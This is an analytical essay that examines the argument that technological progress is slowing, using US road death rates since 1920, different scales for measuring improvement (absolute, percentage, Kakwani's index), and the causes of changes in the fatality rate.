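# Is Technological Progress in Living Standards Slowing? Road Safety and the Argument from Diminishing Gains

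## The argument and the figures behind it

The death rate on American roads fell from 25.54 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1920 to 10.89 in 1940, but only from 1.53 in 2000 to 1.34 in 2020, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026, table FI-200). One explanation is that a death rate cannot go below zero, and by 2000 most of the possible improvement had already happened. If many other measures of how well people live are in the same position, new technology will improve life more slowly from now on, however clever it is. This is the argument from diminishing gains, and it bears on the old economic question of whether living standards in the richest countries still rise as fast as they once did.

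### The road figures and their limits

The death rate per mile is the number of people killed in road crashes in a year for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. In 1920, 12,155 people died and vehicles travelled 47.6 billion miles, which gives a rate of 25.54. Pedestrian deaths are included, even though the distance covers only vehicle travel. Deaths nearly tripled between 1920 and 1940, and the rate fell only because driving grew more than sixfold.

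| Year | Road deaths | Vehicle-miles (billions) | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 12,155 | 47.6 | 25.54 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 302.2 | 10.89 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 2,746.9 | 1.53 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 3,261.8 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 2,903.6 | 1.34 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294.0 | 1.19 |

Stopping in 2020 makes the recent record look worse than it was, because the rate jumped in the first year of the pandemic. The fall since 2000 is 0.42 if measured to 2019, but only 0.19 if measured to 2020. The rate has come down since 2020. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates it at 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Its press release *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the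 first half of 2026, against 1.05 for the same months of 2025. All of these changes are much smaller than the fall of 14.65 between 1920 and 1940.

The mileage for 1920 is the least certain number in the table, because miles driven, unlike deaths, are not individually recorded and have to be estimated. Up to 1920 the mileage column holds only round figures (47,600 million for 1920, then 55,027 million for 1921). The yearly volumes of *Highway Statistics* began in 1947, with data for 1945, according to the Federal Highway Administration's history, so officials compiled the early years afterwards from older reports. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation that keeps a separate count, gives a rate of 18.65 for 1923, compared with 21.02 in FI-200. Errors of that size would not remove the contrast between the early and recent falls. If Americans drove a fifth further in 1920 than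 the table shows, the rate that year was about 21.3, and the fall to 1940 was still more than fifty times the fall from 2000 to 2020. Modern mileage is also an estimate, which the Highway Administration makes from data supplied by the states, according to a footnote to its *Federal-Aid Highway Travel* table for 2001.

The rule for counting deaths also changed in 1976, when the table began to include only people who died within thirty days of the crash. This slightly lowers the later figures relative to the earlier ones. It does not affect comparisons within 1920–1940 or within 2000–2020, because neither period spans the change.

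The National Safety Council uses a wider definition, which includes deaths on private ground, such as driveways and car parks, and deaths up to a year after the crash. For 2021, Human Progress, a website that collects data on long-run improvement, cites the Council's figures of 46,980 deaths and a rate of 1.50, while FI-200 has 43,230 and 1.38. Comparing an early year from one series with a late year from the other can therefore introduce an error of almost a tenth. In the reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States*, Cain's *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities and fatality rates* reprints the federal series under a heading that wrongly gives the unit as deaths per million miles. The correct unit is deaths per 100 million miles, so the figure for 1900 means that 36 people died over 100 million miles.

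### Living standards, the frontier and bounded measures

Economists often use "living standards" to mean income. A review in The New York Review of Books of the economist Robert Gordon's history of American growth, for example, measures them by GDP per capita or real wages. The argument from diminishing gains depends on a broader sense, since a fall in crash deaths would hardly show up in wages. Jason Crawford's newsletter The Roots of Progress quotes a usable list from Gordon: food, clothing, shelter, transportation, health, and working conditions inside and outside the home. Gordon treats entertainment and communications separately because he thinks they kept improving quickly after 1970, but a definition of living standards should include them too.

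The argument is about progress at the technological frontier, meaning improvements that the most advanced countries are the first to make. Poorer countries can improve much faster by adopting what already exists elsewhere. Life expectancy in China rose from 43.7 years in 1960 to 76.4 in 2017, and in the United States from 69.8 to 78.5, according to Cato Unbound's *The World Is Indeed Improving* (2021). For most of that period, China was reaching levels that the United States had already passed. A world average can therefore rise quickly while very little changes at the frontier, so the argument is compatible with decades of rapid improvement in most of the world.

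Gordon's 2012 paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* tracks income per person since 1300 in whichever country was the frontier. In the early twentieth century that was the United States. According to a review of Gordon's book in La Vie des idées, it pioneered the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine before Western Europe and Japan modernised in the same way. But the United States is a doubtful choice of frontier for road safety today, because several other rich countries have lower death rates per mile.

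Progress in a technology is also different from the improvement it brings to people's lives. For example, average-speed cameras time a car between two points, so drivers can't avoid a fine by braking at the camera. Installing them on a British road cost about £1.5 million a mile in the early 2000s and about £100,000 a mile fifteen years later, according to *How experts made driving in Britain safer* (Wigmore, 2019). This is fast progress, but the number of lives the cheaper cameras save depends on how many people were still dying on the roads where they are installed. Someone who accepts the argument from diminishing gains can therefore agree that engineers are as inventive as ever and still expect their inventions to improve people's lives less.

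A bounded measure has a limit it cannot pass. Death rates cannot fall below zero, and the share of homes with some appliance cannot rise above 100 per cent. About 60 per cent of Indonesian households own a refrigerator, according to Human Progress' *Have our screens been the only major tech achievement since the 1970s*, so the share can rise by at most another 40 points. Income has no such limit. A bound follows from how a measure is defined, whereas a floor is a level above zero below which a risk supposedly cannot go in practice. Road deaths are bounded at zero, but whether they also have a floor, and where it lies, depends on cars, roads and drivers.

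### The argument in four premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. The American death rate per mile improved much less between 2000 and 2020 than between 1920 and 1940.
2. It improved less because it was already close to zero.
3. Many other measures of living standards are also close to their limits.
4. So future technology will improve life by less than past technology did.

The first premise is a matter of record, whether the fall is measured in absolute or percentage terms. The rate fell by 57 per cent in the early period and by 12 per cent in the late one.

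The second premise is a claim about causes, and the figures alone do not establish it. Changes in how people drive, what they drive or how the police enforce the law might explain the small improvement just as well. The rate rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, and closeness to zero cannot explain a rise. The size of the number does not show that the rate is close to zero, because 1.34 per 100 million miles is also 13.4 per billion. The premise can sensibly mean either that the remaining rate is small compared with the reduction so far (about 95 per cent of the 1920 rate had gone by 2020) or that the rate is near a floor, and evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

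The third premise extends the argument from road safety to living standards in general. Supporting it requires a survey of other measures, including unbounded ones.

The fourth premise is more of a conclusion, but it does not follow from the other three alone. It also assumes that new technology will mostly act on the measures people already track. Crawford's *Technological stagnation* (The Roots of Progress) gives a reason to doubt this. Any one technology starts slowly, spreads fast and then levels off. Crawford argues that it was not stagnation when electrical power stopped growing quickly once the whole country had electricity, because inventors had by then moved on to something else. On this view, many measures would level off even if invention were healthy. Nintil's blog post *The Great Stagnation* similarly suggests that existing technologies do not seem to be improving more slowly,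 but that fewer fundamentally new ones may be appearing. The fourth premise therefore depends on the supply of new kinds of improvement, which road deaths do not measure.

The version above is a reconstruction, since no agreed founding text contains all four steps, but parts of it are easy to find. Wigmore comes close to the second premise when he writes of British roads that "the greater the gains, the harder they are to keep making", and he adds that the same law holds in other fields. The economist Charles Kenny reaches a conclusion similar to the argument's in the Center for Global Development's *Is The Rate of Global Progress at a Peak?*. He expects progress to slow because population growth is ending, education has levelled off in rich countries and research yields less for the same effort, none of which involves measures near zero. He notes that the United States has 25 times as many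 crop researchers as in 1960, while corn yields have risen only linearly.

The argument from diminishing gains is related to the better-known stagnation thesis, which Gordon and the economist Tyler Cowen made prominent. According to that thesis, living standards in the richest countries have improved more slowly since about 1970 than in the century before. The thesis describes the slowdown without specifying its cause, and its supporters disagree about whether it will last. Diminishing gains are one possible cause and, if they are real, a reason to expect the slowdown to continue.

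### Three meanings of "slowing"

Much of the disagreement about whether progress is slowing comes from the word "slowing". It can mean that the absolute gains are getting smaller, that the percentage gains are getting smaller, or that people benefit less.

"Smaller steps" here means smaller absolute improvements, measured as the starting value minus the final one. By this definition, the second premise is almost pure arithmetic, because a rate of 1.53 cannot fall by 14.65. That leaves only the third premise to argue about, which requires asking whether each measure of living standards has a limit and how far away that limit is. But the conclusion is then very weak, because even an invention that ended all road deaths tomorrow would count as a slowdown, since it would lower the rate by only about one death per 100 million miles.

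A lower bound of zero gives no reason to expect smaller percentage improvements, because a rate can halve every twenty years for ever without reaching zero. For percentages, the argument therefore depends on the second premise, that as a risk gets smaller, removing a tenth of what remains gets harder, whether because of a floor or because the easy remedies come first. Wigmore's remark about British roads is a claim of this kind, but his own figures fit it poorly, since British road deaths fell by 45 per cent between 2006 and 2015 from a level that was already low for Europe.

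The choice between steps and percentages can decide how a given record looks. In a reply to Cowen, who had written that most cars are not much better than those of 1969 except in safety, the economist David Henderson measured the gain in safety by the death rate per mile. It fell from 5.04 in 1969 to 1.18 in 2016, he wrote in Econlib's *Are cars much better than 50 years ago*, a drop of more than 76 per cent, and he called the increase in safety immense. As a step it is 3.86, about a quarter of what the twenty years before 1940 brought. (FI-200 has 5.18 for 1969; Henderson's lower figure probably comes from a series that applies the thirty-day rule to earlier years.)

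The fourth premise is about the last meaning, a smaller benefit to people, and neither steps nor percentages settle whether the benefit has shrunk. Inferring smaller benefits from smaller steps requires assuming that a cut of a given size in the death rate is worth about the same whenever it comes. There are reasons to doubt this. Americans drove almost ten times as far in 2020 as in 1940, so a cut of 0.1 in the rate now saves almost ten times as many lives a year as it would have then. Americans are also far richer now, and may be willing to pay more to be a little safer.

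## Absolute, proportional and other ways to measure improvement

The American road death rate, measured in deaths per 100 million miles driven, fell 77 times as much between 1920 and 1940 as between 2000 and 2020. In percentage terms, the early fall was less than five times the later one. Measured in miles driven per death, the improvement was larger in the recent period. All three comparisons use the same data, so anyone who uses road deaths as evidence of a slowdown has to choose a scale and justify the choice.

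### Five twenty-year windows

The Federal Highway Administration's yearly figures cover five windows of twenty years.

| Window | Rate at start | Rate at end | Absolute fall | Percentage fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–40 | 25.54 | 10.89 | 14.65 | 57% | 4.3% |
| 1940–60 | 10.89 | 5.06 | 5.83 | 54% | 3.8% |
| 1960–80 | 5.06 | 3.35 | 1.71 | 34% | 2.1% |
| 1980–2000 | 3.35 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 54% | 3.9% |
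| 2000–20 | 1.53 | 1.34 | 0.19 | 12% | 0.7% |

The last column comes from the formula

fall per year = ln(start ÷ end) ÷ years

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1920–40, 25.54 ÷ 10.89 is 2.345, the logarithm of that is 0.852, and dividing by twenty years gives 0.043, or 4.3 per cent a year. The formula makes windows of different lengths comparable, and it gives the same answer for deaths per mile as for miles per death. At the pace of 1920–40 the death rate halves every sixteen years or so. At the pace of 2000–20 halving it would take about a century. (The published rates have only two decimals. Working directly from deaths and miles gives 0.6 per cent for the last window and leaves the others unchanged.)

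The absolute falls fit the argument from diminishing gains fairly well, since they get smaller in every window but one, but the percentage falls fit it badly. The rate fell almost as fast in percentage terms between 1980 and 2000 as between 1920 and 1940, although it started at about an eighth of its 1920 level. If each further 10 per cent cut were harder to achieve than the last, the decline should not have sped up from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent a year.

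The rate also moved a good deal within the slow window of 1960–80. It rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, then dropped to 3.25 by 1976 and edged up again. The thirty-day rule, introduced in 1976, makes progress in this window look slightly faster than it was, so the true pace was probably a little below 2.1 per cent. Only the most recent of the five windows combines a very low rate with very slow proportional progress.

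### Low starting level and slower pace

The absolute fall in a rate equals the starting rate multiplied by the share removed. This is 25.54 × 0.574 for 1920–40 and 1.53 × 0.124 for 2000–20. The starting rate was 16.7 times as high in the earlier period and the share removed was 4.6 times as large, so the absolute fall was about 77 times as large.

If the rate had fallen after 2000 at the same proportional pace as in 1920–40, it would have gone from 1.53 to 0.65, a fall of 0.88. The low starting level therefore accounts for the difference between the 1920–40 fall of 14.65 and 0.88, and the slower pace accounts for the difference between 0.88 and the actual fall of 0.19.

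The share of the contrast explained by the starting level depends on the order of the steps. If the starting level is changed first, it accounts for 13.77 of the total difference of 14.46, or 95 per cent. If the pace is changed first, by applying the pace of 2000–20 to the rate of 1920, the fall would have been 3.17, and the slower pace accounts for 79 per cent of the contrast. The ratios of 16.7 for the starting level and 4.6 for the pace are the same in either order, so they are the safer summary.

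Only the second ratio needs a causal explanation, so the argument's second premise must account for it. The first ratio follows from 1.53 being smaller than 25.54, and would exist no matter how inventive engineers had been since 2000.

### How much depends on the end points

Leaving out the pandemic jump of 2020 makes the recent percentage declines considerably larger. From 2000 to 2019 the rate fell by 27 per cent, or 1.7 per cent a year, which is about two fifths of the 1920–40 pace instead of about a sixth. At the early pace, the rate would have fallen by 0.85 over those nineteen years, twice the actual 0.42. From 2000 to 2024 the decline was 1.0 per cent a year, and NHTSA's estimated rate of 1.10 for 2025 would raise that to 1.3 per cent. Progress since 2000 was slower than in 1920–40 whichever of these end years is used, but how much slower is quite uncertain.

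The recent slowdown was also abrupt. The rate fell by 3.2 per cent a year in the ten years to 2010, when it reached 1.11, and it was still 1.11 in 2019, before the pandemic. If the risk had been getting steadily harder to reduce, the fall would more likely have tapered off.

The early window was just as uneven. The rate fell from 25.54 in 1920 to 15.77 in 1926, then stalled for eight years at more than ten times its present level. It was 15.88 in 1934, and fell sharply again after 1937. Progress was also slow for a longer period after the Second World War. From 1949 to 1969 the rate fell by 1.6 per cent a year, about the same as in the twenty years to 2019, although it was still between four and six times as high as in 2024. Choosing this period is a little unfair, because it is the slowest twenty-year stretch between 1920 and 2000, but it shows that slow progress can have causes unrelated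 to a limit.

The doubtful mileage estimates for the early 1920s also affect the percentages. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated the miles driven. If the federal series starts in 1923 instead of 1920, the pace of improvement up to 1940 drops from 4.3 per cent a year to 3.9, the same as in 1980–2000.

### Miles driven per death

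The reciprocal of the death rate per mile is the number of miles Americans drive for each person killed. The table below shows this figure and two other measures. The per-person figures use population counts from the census, which is taken every ten years.

| Year | Miles per death (millions) | Deaths per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.9 | 11.5 | 131.6 |
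| 1940 | 9.2 | 24.9 | 101.4 |
| 1960 | 19.7 | 20.3 | 49.3 |
| 1980 | 29.9 | 22.6 | 32.8 |
| 2000 | 65.5 | 14.9 | 18.9 |
| 2020 | 74.4 | 11.8 | 14.1 |

Miles per death rose by 5.3 million between 1920 and 1940, by 35.6 million between 1980 and 2000, and by 8.9 million between 2000 and 2020. (Using the rounded rates gives 35.5 and 9.3 million for the last two periods.) This scale reverses the order of the first and last periods, so that even the poor record of 2000–20 is better than that of 1920–40. Ending the last period in 2019 would raise its gain to 24.2 million.

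Suppose that a lifetime of driving comes to 500,000 miles. In 1920 there was one death, of a driver, passenger or pedestrian, for about every 8 lifetimes of driving. By 1940 there was one for every 18, by 2000 one for every 131 and by 2020 one for every 149. The number of lifetimes per death rose by 10 between 1920 and 1940 and by 18 between 2000 and 2020, but the number of deaths per thousand lifetimes fell by 73 in the earlier period and by one in the later period.

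Miles per death, the reciprocal of the death rate, exaggerates late gains because it has no upper limit. Halving the death rate of 1920 would have added 3.9 million miles per death, whereas halving that of 2000 would add 65 million. Fuel economy works the same way. Over the same distance, replacing a 10-mpg car with a 20-mpg one saves more fuel than replacing a 20-mpg car with a 40-mpg one, although the second change adds twice as many miles per gallon. Progress measured in miles per death could appear to accelerate until the death rate was almost zero, even as each new gain saved fewer people.

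### Deaths per person and per vehicle

Changing the denominator from miles to people makes a bigger difference than changing the scale. Deaths per 100,000 people more than doubled between 1920 and 1940, from 11.5 to 24.9, and fell by 21 per cent between 2000 and 2020. An American was about as likely to die on the roads in 2020 as in 1920. The National Safety Council, which counts somewhat more deaths, puts the peak at 30.8 in 1937, well within the period when the rate per mile was improving fastest, and the 2023 rate at 13.4.

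Deaths per person equal deaths per mile multiplied by miles driven per person. Between 1920 and 1940 deaths per mile fell by more than half, but miles driven per person rose fivefold, from about 450 a year to about 2,300. Between 2000 and 2020 deaths per mile fell by 12 per cent and miles per person by 10 per cent, so almost half of the recent improvement per person came from driving less. Much of the drop in driving was due to the pandemic, so 2020 is a misleading end point here too, although this time it makes the record look better.

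Deaths per registered vehicle fell by 23 per cent between 1920 and 1940 and by 25 per cent between 2000 and 2020. The earlier fall was smaller than the fall in deaths per mile because the average vehicle travelled much farther in 1940 than in 1920. The argument's first premise, that safety improved much less after 2000 than before the war, is therefore true of deaths per mile, in both absolute and percentage terms, but not of every reasonable measure of road safety.

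Even within one period, an improvement can look modest or large depending on the measure. Wikipedia's *Motor vehicle fatality rate in U.S. by year* reports that between 1979 and 2005, yearly deaths fell by 15 per cent and deaths per person by 35 per cent. Over the same years, the federal rate per mile fell by 56 per cent.

### Who promoted the per-mile rate

Deaths per mile became the standard measure partly because it suited the car industry, which promoted it. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* summarises a history by Itai Vardi of Boston University. In the early 1920s newspapers reported individual tragedies or the year's total, and in 1922 the Los Angeles Times blamed "the buzzwagon" for nearly 15,000 deaths. The industry's trade publications preferred deaths per mile, which let car companies point to improvement while the total climbed.

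In 1924 a national safety conference under Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, adopted the measure the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce wanted, deaths per vehicle rather than deaths per mile, perhaps because mileage estimates were only a year old. Magazine readers were familiar with per-mile figures by the 1950s, when Time reported that motoring had been getting safer for 25 years. The rate had fallen from 16 in 1930 to 6.5, but the yearly total of 36,300 deaths was not far below the 1941 record.

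NHTSA later adopted the per-mile rate. Vardi argues that it did so partly because the rate helped to show that the agency's programmes worked. He cites a statement from the 1990s that called 1992, when 39,250 people died, "a very good year for traffic safety". That was also the lowest total since 1962, which weakens his example.

The per-mile rate can be useful to an industry and still be the right measure. The National Academies' *World and U.S. Safety Trends* defends it on the grounds that the public expects the authorities to provide safe roads, and that most road-safety measures act on risk per mile. If a junction redesign prevents a tenth of the crashes there but traffic grows by a fifth, the total will still rise and the redesign will look like a failure. The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, goes further and calls simple totals the least useful way to follow trends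 in safety.

Health researchers usually prefer deaths per person, because it allows comparison with other injuries and diseases. They object, in a passage the National Academies quote at length, that the per-mile rate treats extra travel as compensation for extra deaths. The rate also hides any gain from moving people onto buses and trains, where the risk is usually much lower. The National Academies defend the rate by contrasting road travel with smoking, since few people would make reducing deaths per cigarette smoked a goal of health policy. The contrast is fair to the extent that the extra miles benefit people. Most people drive to get somewhere, though some of the extra mileage surely reflects towns where there is no other way to get around.

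Organisations do not always lead with their own field's measure. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999) describes deaths per person as the public health measure and deaths per mile as the traffic safety indicator. Yet the CDC, the federal public health agency, opened this account of a public health success with the per-mile rate, which had fallen by 90 per cent since 1925. Deaths per person were higher in 1997, at 16 per 100,000 people, than in 1920.

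Brubaker (2017), in *Life and Death Every Quarter Hour*, points out that campaigns to end road deaths use the total number of deaths. For them, more driving does not make any number of deaths acceptable. Litman (2017), in *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm*, uses deaths per person to blame the amount of driving rather than poor safety programmes. He notes that New York and San Francisco have about 4 deaths a year per 100,000 residents, while Memphis and Miami have more than 16.

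Each measure leaves something out. The per-mile rate doesn't account for how much people drive or how many are in the vehicle, so a mile driven by a full minibus counts the same as a mile driven by a lone commuter. Because it includes pedestrian deaths, it would also improve if people became too frightened to walk. Deaths per person leave out the benefits of travel and can fall because people stay at home. Deaths per vehicle don't account for distance, and the total doesn't account for the size of the country. None of the four measures includes people who are injured but survive.

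### Kakwani's index for measures with a limit

Economists who compare living standards across countries have the same problem with life expectancy and schooling, which also have limits. In *Performance and Inequality in Health*, Apouey and Silber (2016) give an example in which infant survival rises from 0.90 to 0.91 in one country and from 0.98 to 0.99 in another. The absolute gains are equal, and the first country's gain is larger as a proportion of its starting level. But the second country has halved its infant death rate, while the first has cut its rate by a tenth, and most people would think the second had done something harder.

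The economist Nanak Kakwani proposed an index that agrees with this judgement. Kakwani (1993), in *Performance in Living Standards*, derived it from axioms, meaning conditions that any good measure of improvement ought to meet. If a measure has a minimum m and a maximum M, and rises from x₁ to x₂, the improvement is

[(M − x₁)^(1−r) − (M − x₂)^(1−r)] ÷ (M − m)^(1−r)

where r lies between 0 and 1. The index works on the shortfall, the distance still to go to the maximum. With r at 0 it would be the ordinary absolute change, and the higher r is, the more a late gain counts relative to an early one. At r = 1 the formula no longer works, and Kakwani put a logarithmic version in its place:

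[ln(M − x₁) − ln(M − x₂)] ÷ ln(M − m)

Most of the axioms are hard to dispute. The index should be positive when things get better and negative when they get worse, a higher end point should give a higher score, and the improvements over two successive periods should add up to the improvement over both. The axiom that matters most is upward sensitivity, which requires a step of a given size to count for more when it starts from a higher level. Another axiom, comparability, rules out comparing two countries when one is so close to the limit that it could not have matched the other's improvement.

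The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura uses the logarithmic version in *Augmented Human Development*, a chapter of his 2022 book on living standards since 1870. He sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years and the maximum at 85, and compares a rise from 30 to 40 years with one from 70 to 80. On the linear scale of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and income, both rises add about 0.15. On Kakwani's scale, the first raises the index from 0.04 to 0.09 and the second raises it from 0.35 to 0.61. The second rise counts for about five and a half times as much because it cuts the remaining shortfall by two thirds, from 15 years to 5, while the first cuts it by less than a fifth.

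With these limits, the logarithmic score reaches 1 at 84 years, not at the maximum of 85 as Prados de la Escosura writes. It is undefined at 85, because the formula requires the logarithm of zero. The score also depends on the units, so the rise from 70 to 80 years scores 0.26 when life is measured in years but 0.16 when it is measured in months. Apouey and Silber reject the logarithmic version for that reason and use only values of r below 1. The choice of units does not affect comparisons between two periods of the same measure, since it changes both scores by the same factor, but it does affect how much weight health gets when an index adds it to income.

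In Prados de la Escosura's world averages, whether progress in life expectancy slowed markedly after 1980 or hardly at all depends on the scale. On the linear scale, life expectancy improved by 0.208 in the thirty years from 1950 to 1980 and by 0.138 in the next thirty-five, so the yearly gain fell by more than two fifths. On Kakwani's scale, the yearly gain calculated from the same death records fell by less than a tenth.

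The economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden thinks this builds the answer into the measure. His review of the book, *A silly debate?* (2022), points out that a rise in life expectancy from 82 to 83 years lifts the index from 0.74 to 0.83, as if the health of the whole population had improved by an eighth. Fast progress at high levels then follows from the assumption that late gains are harder and deserve more credit. Amendola, Gabbuti and Vecchi (2023), in *The use of composite indices in economic history*, also advise against such scales and argue that the choice of formula expresses the historian's own values. Prados de la Escosura (2022), in *A not-so-silly debate!*, dismisses van Zanden's criticism as the product of a hasty reading. His scale doesn't always give a more favourable picture. It put the world's life expectancy in 2015 at 0.38, where the linear scale had 0.80, and in an earlier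 paper he described its results as much less optimistic than the UN's.

His case for the scale is mixed. One of his reasons is that the quality of life improves along with its length, so a later year is worth more than an earlier one. For schooling, his chart shows quality rising faster than quantity. For health, the relationship is close to a straight line, and ten more years of life add roughly 8.7 healthy years whether life expectancy starts at 40 or 70. That is a good reason to trust life expectancy as a measure of health, but it doesn't support counting later years for more.

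He also quotes a remark by the economist Partha Dasgupta that seems to me to settle what the index is for. Dasgupta allowed that equal increments may be "of less and less ethical worth" as life expectancy rises, but said the index should still give them more weight because it measures performance. Such an index assumes that further gains are harder to achieve, so it can't also be evidence that progress has become difficult, and it doesn't measure how much people benefit.

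For road deaths the limit is zero, so the shortfall is the death rate. The numerator of Kakwani's logarithmic formula then becomes ln(start) − ln(end), which is the proportional measure used for the five windows above, before dividing by the number of years. The absolute fall is the case r = 0, and miles per death correspond to r = 2, beyond the range that Kakwani allowed. The lead of 1920–40 over 2000–20 shrinks as r rises, from 77 to 1 at r = 0 to 22 to 1 at r = 0.5 and 6.4 to 1 at r = 1, and it disappears at about r = 1.8. To rank 2000–20 higher on deaths per mile, one has to give late gains even more weight than Kakwani's index does.

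With r at 0.5, abolishing road deaths in 2000 would have scored less than the improvement of 1920–40. Under Kakwani's comparability axiom, the two periods therefore cannot be compared, either on this scale or on the absolute one. That seems a sound reason not to treat a smaller absolute fall as a failure of invention.

Permanyer, in *Measuring achievement and shortfall improvements in a consistent way*, objects that Kakwani's index uses only the shortfall, such as the share of children unvaccinated, when one could just as well use the achievement, the share vaccinated. The two measures can rank the same records differently. For road safety, the achievement would be the share of miles driven without a death, which was already above 99.9999 per cent in 1920. All the figures are so close to 1 that any moderate version of Permanyer's achievement index gives almost the same result as the absolute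 fall, about 77 to 1.

### Matching the scale to the question

We can estimate the benefit to people by multiplying the absolute fall in deaths per mile by the distance driven. At the 1920 rate, about 44,300 more people would have died over the mileage driven in 1940. At the 2000 rate, about 5,500 more would have died over the mileage driven in 2020. The ratio of the earlier gain to the later one is 8 to 1 by this measure, compared with 77 to 1 before multiplying by distance, because people drove so much more in 2020 than in 1940. Relative to population, it is about 20 to 1. The 1940 figure is probably too high, since people might not have driven six times as far as in 1920 if the roads had stayed as deadly.

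Percentage falls are a fairer measure of the pace of invention than absolute falls, because most safety measures remove a share of the deaths that would otherwise occur. The CDC, for example, reports that laws allowing police to stop unbelted drivers cut death rates by between 13 and 46 per cent. If engineers did equally well every decade, each time producing a new device that prevented a fifth of the remaining deaths, the percentage fall would stay constant but the absolute fall would shrink by a fifth each decade. A shrinking absolute fall is therefore to be expected even when invention is steady. It is more worrying that the percentage fall also shrank in 2000–20.

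Deaths per mile are the right measure for judging cars and roads, and deaths per person are the right measure for judging how dangerous life is. Living standards include both safety and the freedom to travel, so neither measure is enough alone. Between the wars, deaths per mile fell in America, but people drove so much more that their risk of dying on the road rose. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much they valued the extra travel.

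Miles per death is useful for questions such as how far a fleet of vehicles will travel, on average, before its next fatal crash. It is a poor measure of progress, as the example of the imaginary driver illustrates.

Percentage declines are not a fair measure of improvement if the death rate has a floor above zero, because only the part above the floor can be removed. If the floor were 1.0, the removable part would have fallen from 0.53 in 2000 to 0.11 in 2019, or by 8.3 per cent a year, faster than the 4.5 per cent a year between 1920 and 1940. A defender of the second premise could therefore use a floor to explain the slow percentage declines, but would need independent evidence that one exists. A floor of 1.0 is hard to believe because several other rich countries already have lower rates.

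## What makes the American death rate per mile rise and fall

The death rate per mile is a good measure of technology only if technology accounts for most of its ups and downs. NHTSA's estimates suggest that it did not in the period the argument relies on. Safety equipment in cars cut the rate about as fast between 2000 and 2019 as it had between 1980 and 2000. But the combined effect of everything else, such as who is driving, how fast they drive, how sober they are, and who else is on the road, stopped improving.

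### Crashes per mile and deaths per crash

The death rate is the product of two numbers, how often vehicles crash and how often a crash kills someone:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

Both measures in the table are calculated from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Vehicle Safety Data* for the 1990s. For 2019, they are calculated from federal counts of deaths and miles driven, and from the 6,756,000 police-reported crashes in NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2021).

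| Year | Crashes per 100 million miles | Deaths per 1,000 crashes | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 302 | 6.9 | 2.08 |
| 1999 | 233 | 6.6 | 1.55 |
| 2019 | 207 | 5.4 | 1.11 |

In the 1990s almost all of the improvement in the death rate per mile came from having fewer crashes. Over the next twenty years crashes per mile fell by 11 per cent and deaths per crash by 19 per cent, so most of the improvement came from more people surviving crashes. This split is rough, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police and NHTSA redesigned the survey behind its crash estimates in 2016. A device that prevents only minor crashes would also raise deaths per crash without making any crash deadlier.

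The injury rate is a partial check on the death rate. It fell from 120 per 100 million miles in 1999 to 84 in 2019, the figure in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2019* (2021). This 30 per cent fall is close to the 28 per cent fall in the death rate.

Some causes affect only one of the two numbers. Seat belts and trauma care help people survive crashes but don't prevent them. NHTSA cites research in which giving blood to severely bleeding patients before they reached hospital cut their deaths by 37 per cent. Drinking and inexperience mainly make crashes more likely. Road design can affect either number, according to the review *Analyzing road safety in the United States* (Oster and Strong, 2013). Turning lanes, roundabouts and barriers between opposing traffic prevent crashes, while crash cushions and poles that break away on impact make them less deadly.

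Speed affects both numbers, but raising the speed limit doesn't always increase total deaths. When states raised limits on rural interstates after 1987, deaths on those roads often rose. But deaths on the interstates and parallel roads combined fell, apparently because some drivers moved back to the interstates.

The mix of road users also affects the death rate. Oster and Strong report that when one car in a collision weighs half as much as the other, its driver is about twelve times as likely to die as the other driver. A heavier vehicle can therefore protect its own occupants while making the road more dangerous for everyone else.

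### Lives saved by vehicle equipment

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, is the most thorough attempt to isolate the effect of vehicles. It starts from records of actual deaths and estimates how many people would have died without the safety equipment. Suppose that 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes, all in cars with air bags and with steering columns that absorb energy on impact. NHTSA's earlier studies found that air bags prevent 25.3 per cent of such deaths, so without air bags 510 drivers would have died. Belts prevent 42 per cent, so without belts as well the number would have been 879. With the rigid steering columns of 1960 too, it would have been 1,000, so the equipment saved 619 lives.

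Doing this for every recorded death gives a total of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts account for more than half. Kahane admits that the method takes "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the people who were saved. The method also assumes that people would have driven as much, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars.

The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that vehicle equipment, including the greater use of belts, would alone have cut the risk to 44 per cent of its 1960 level, and that all other causes together would have cut it to 43 per cent. Combined, they cut it to 19 per cent (0.44 × 0.43). Most of the reduction from vehicle equipment came after 1984. Most of the reduction from other causes came between 1965 and 1975, when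 the baby-boom generation began to grow out of its most dangerous driving age, many interstates opened, more women drove, and the oil crisis brought a national speed limit of 55 mph.

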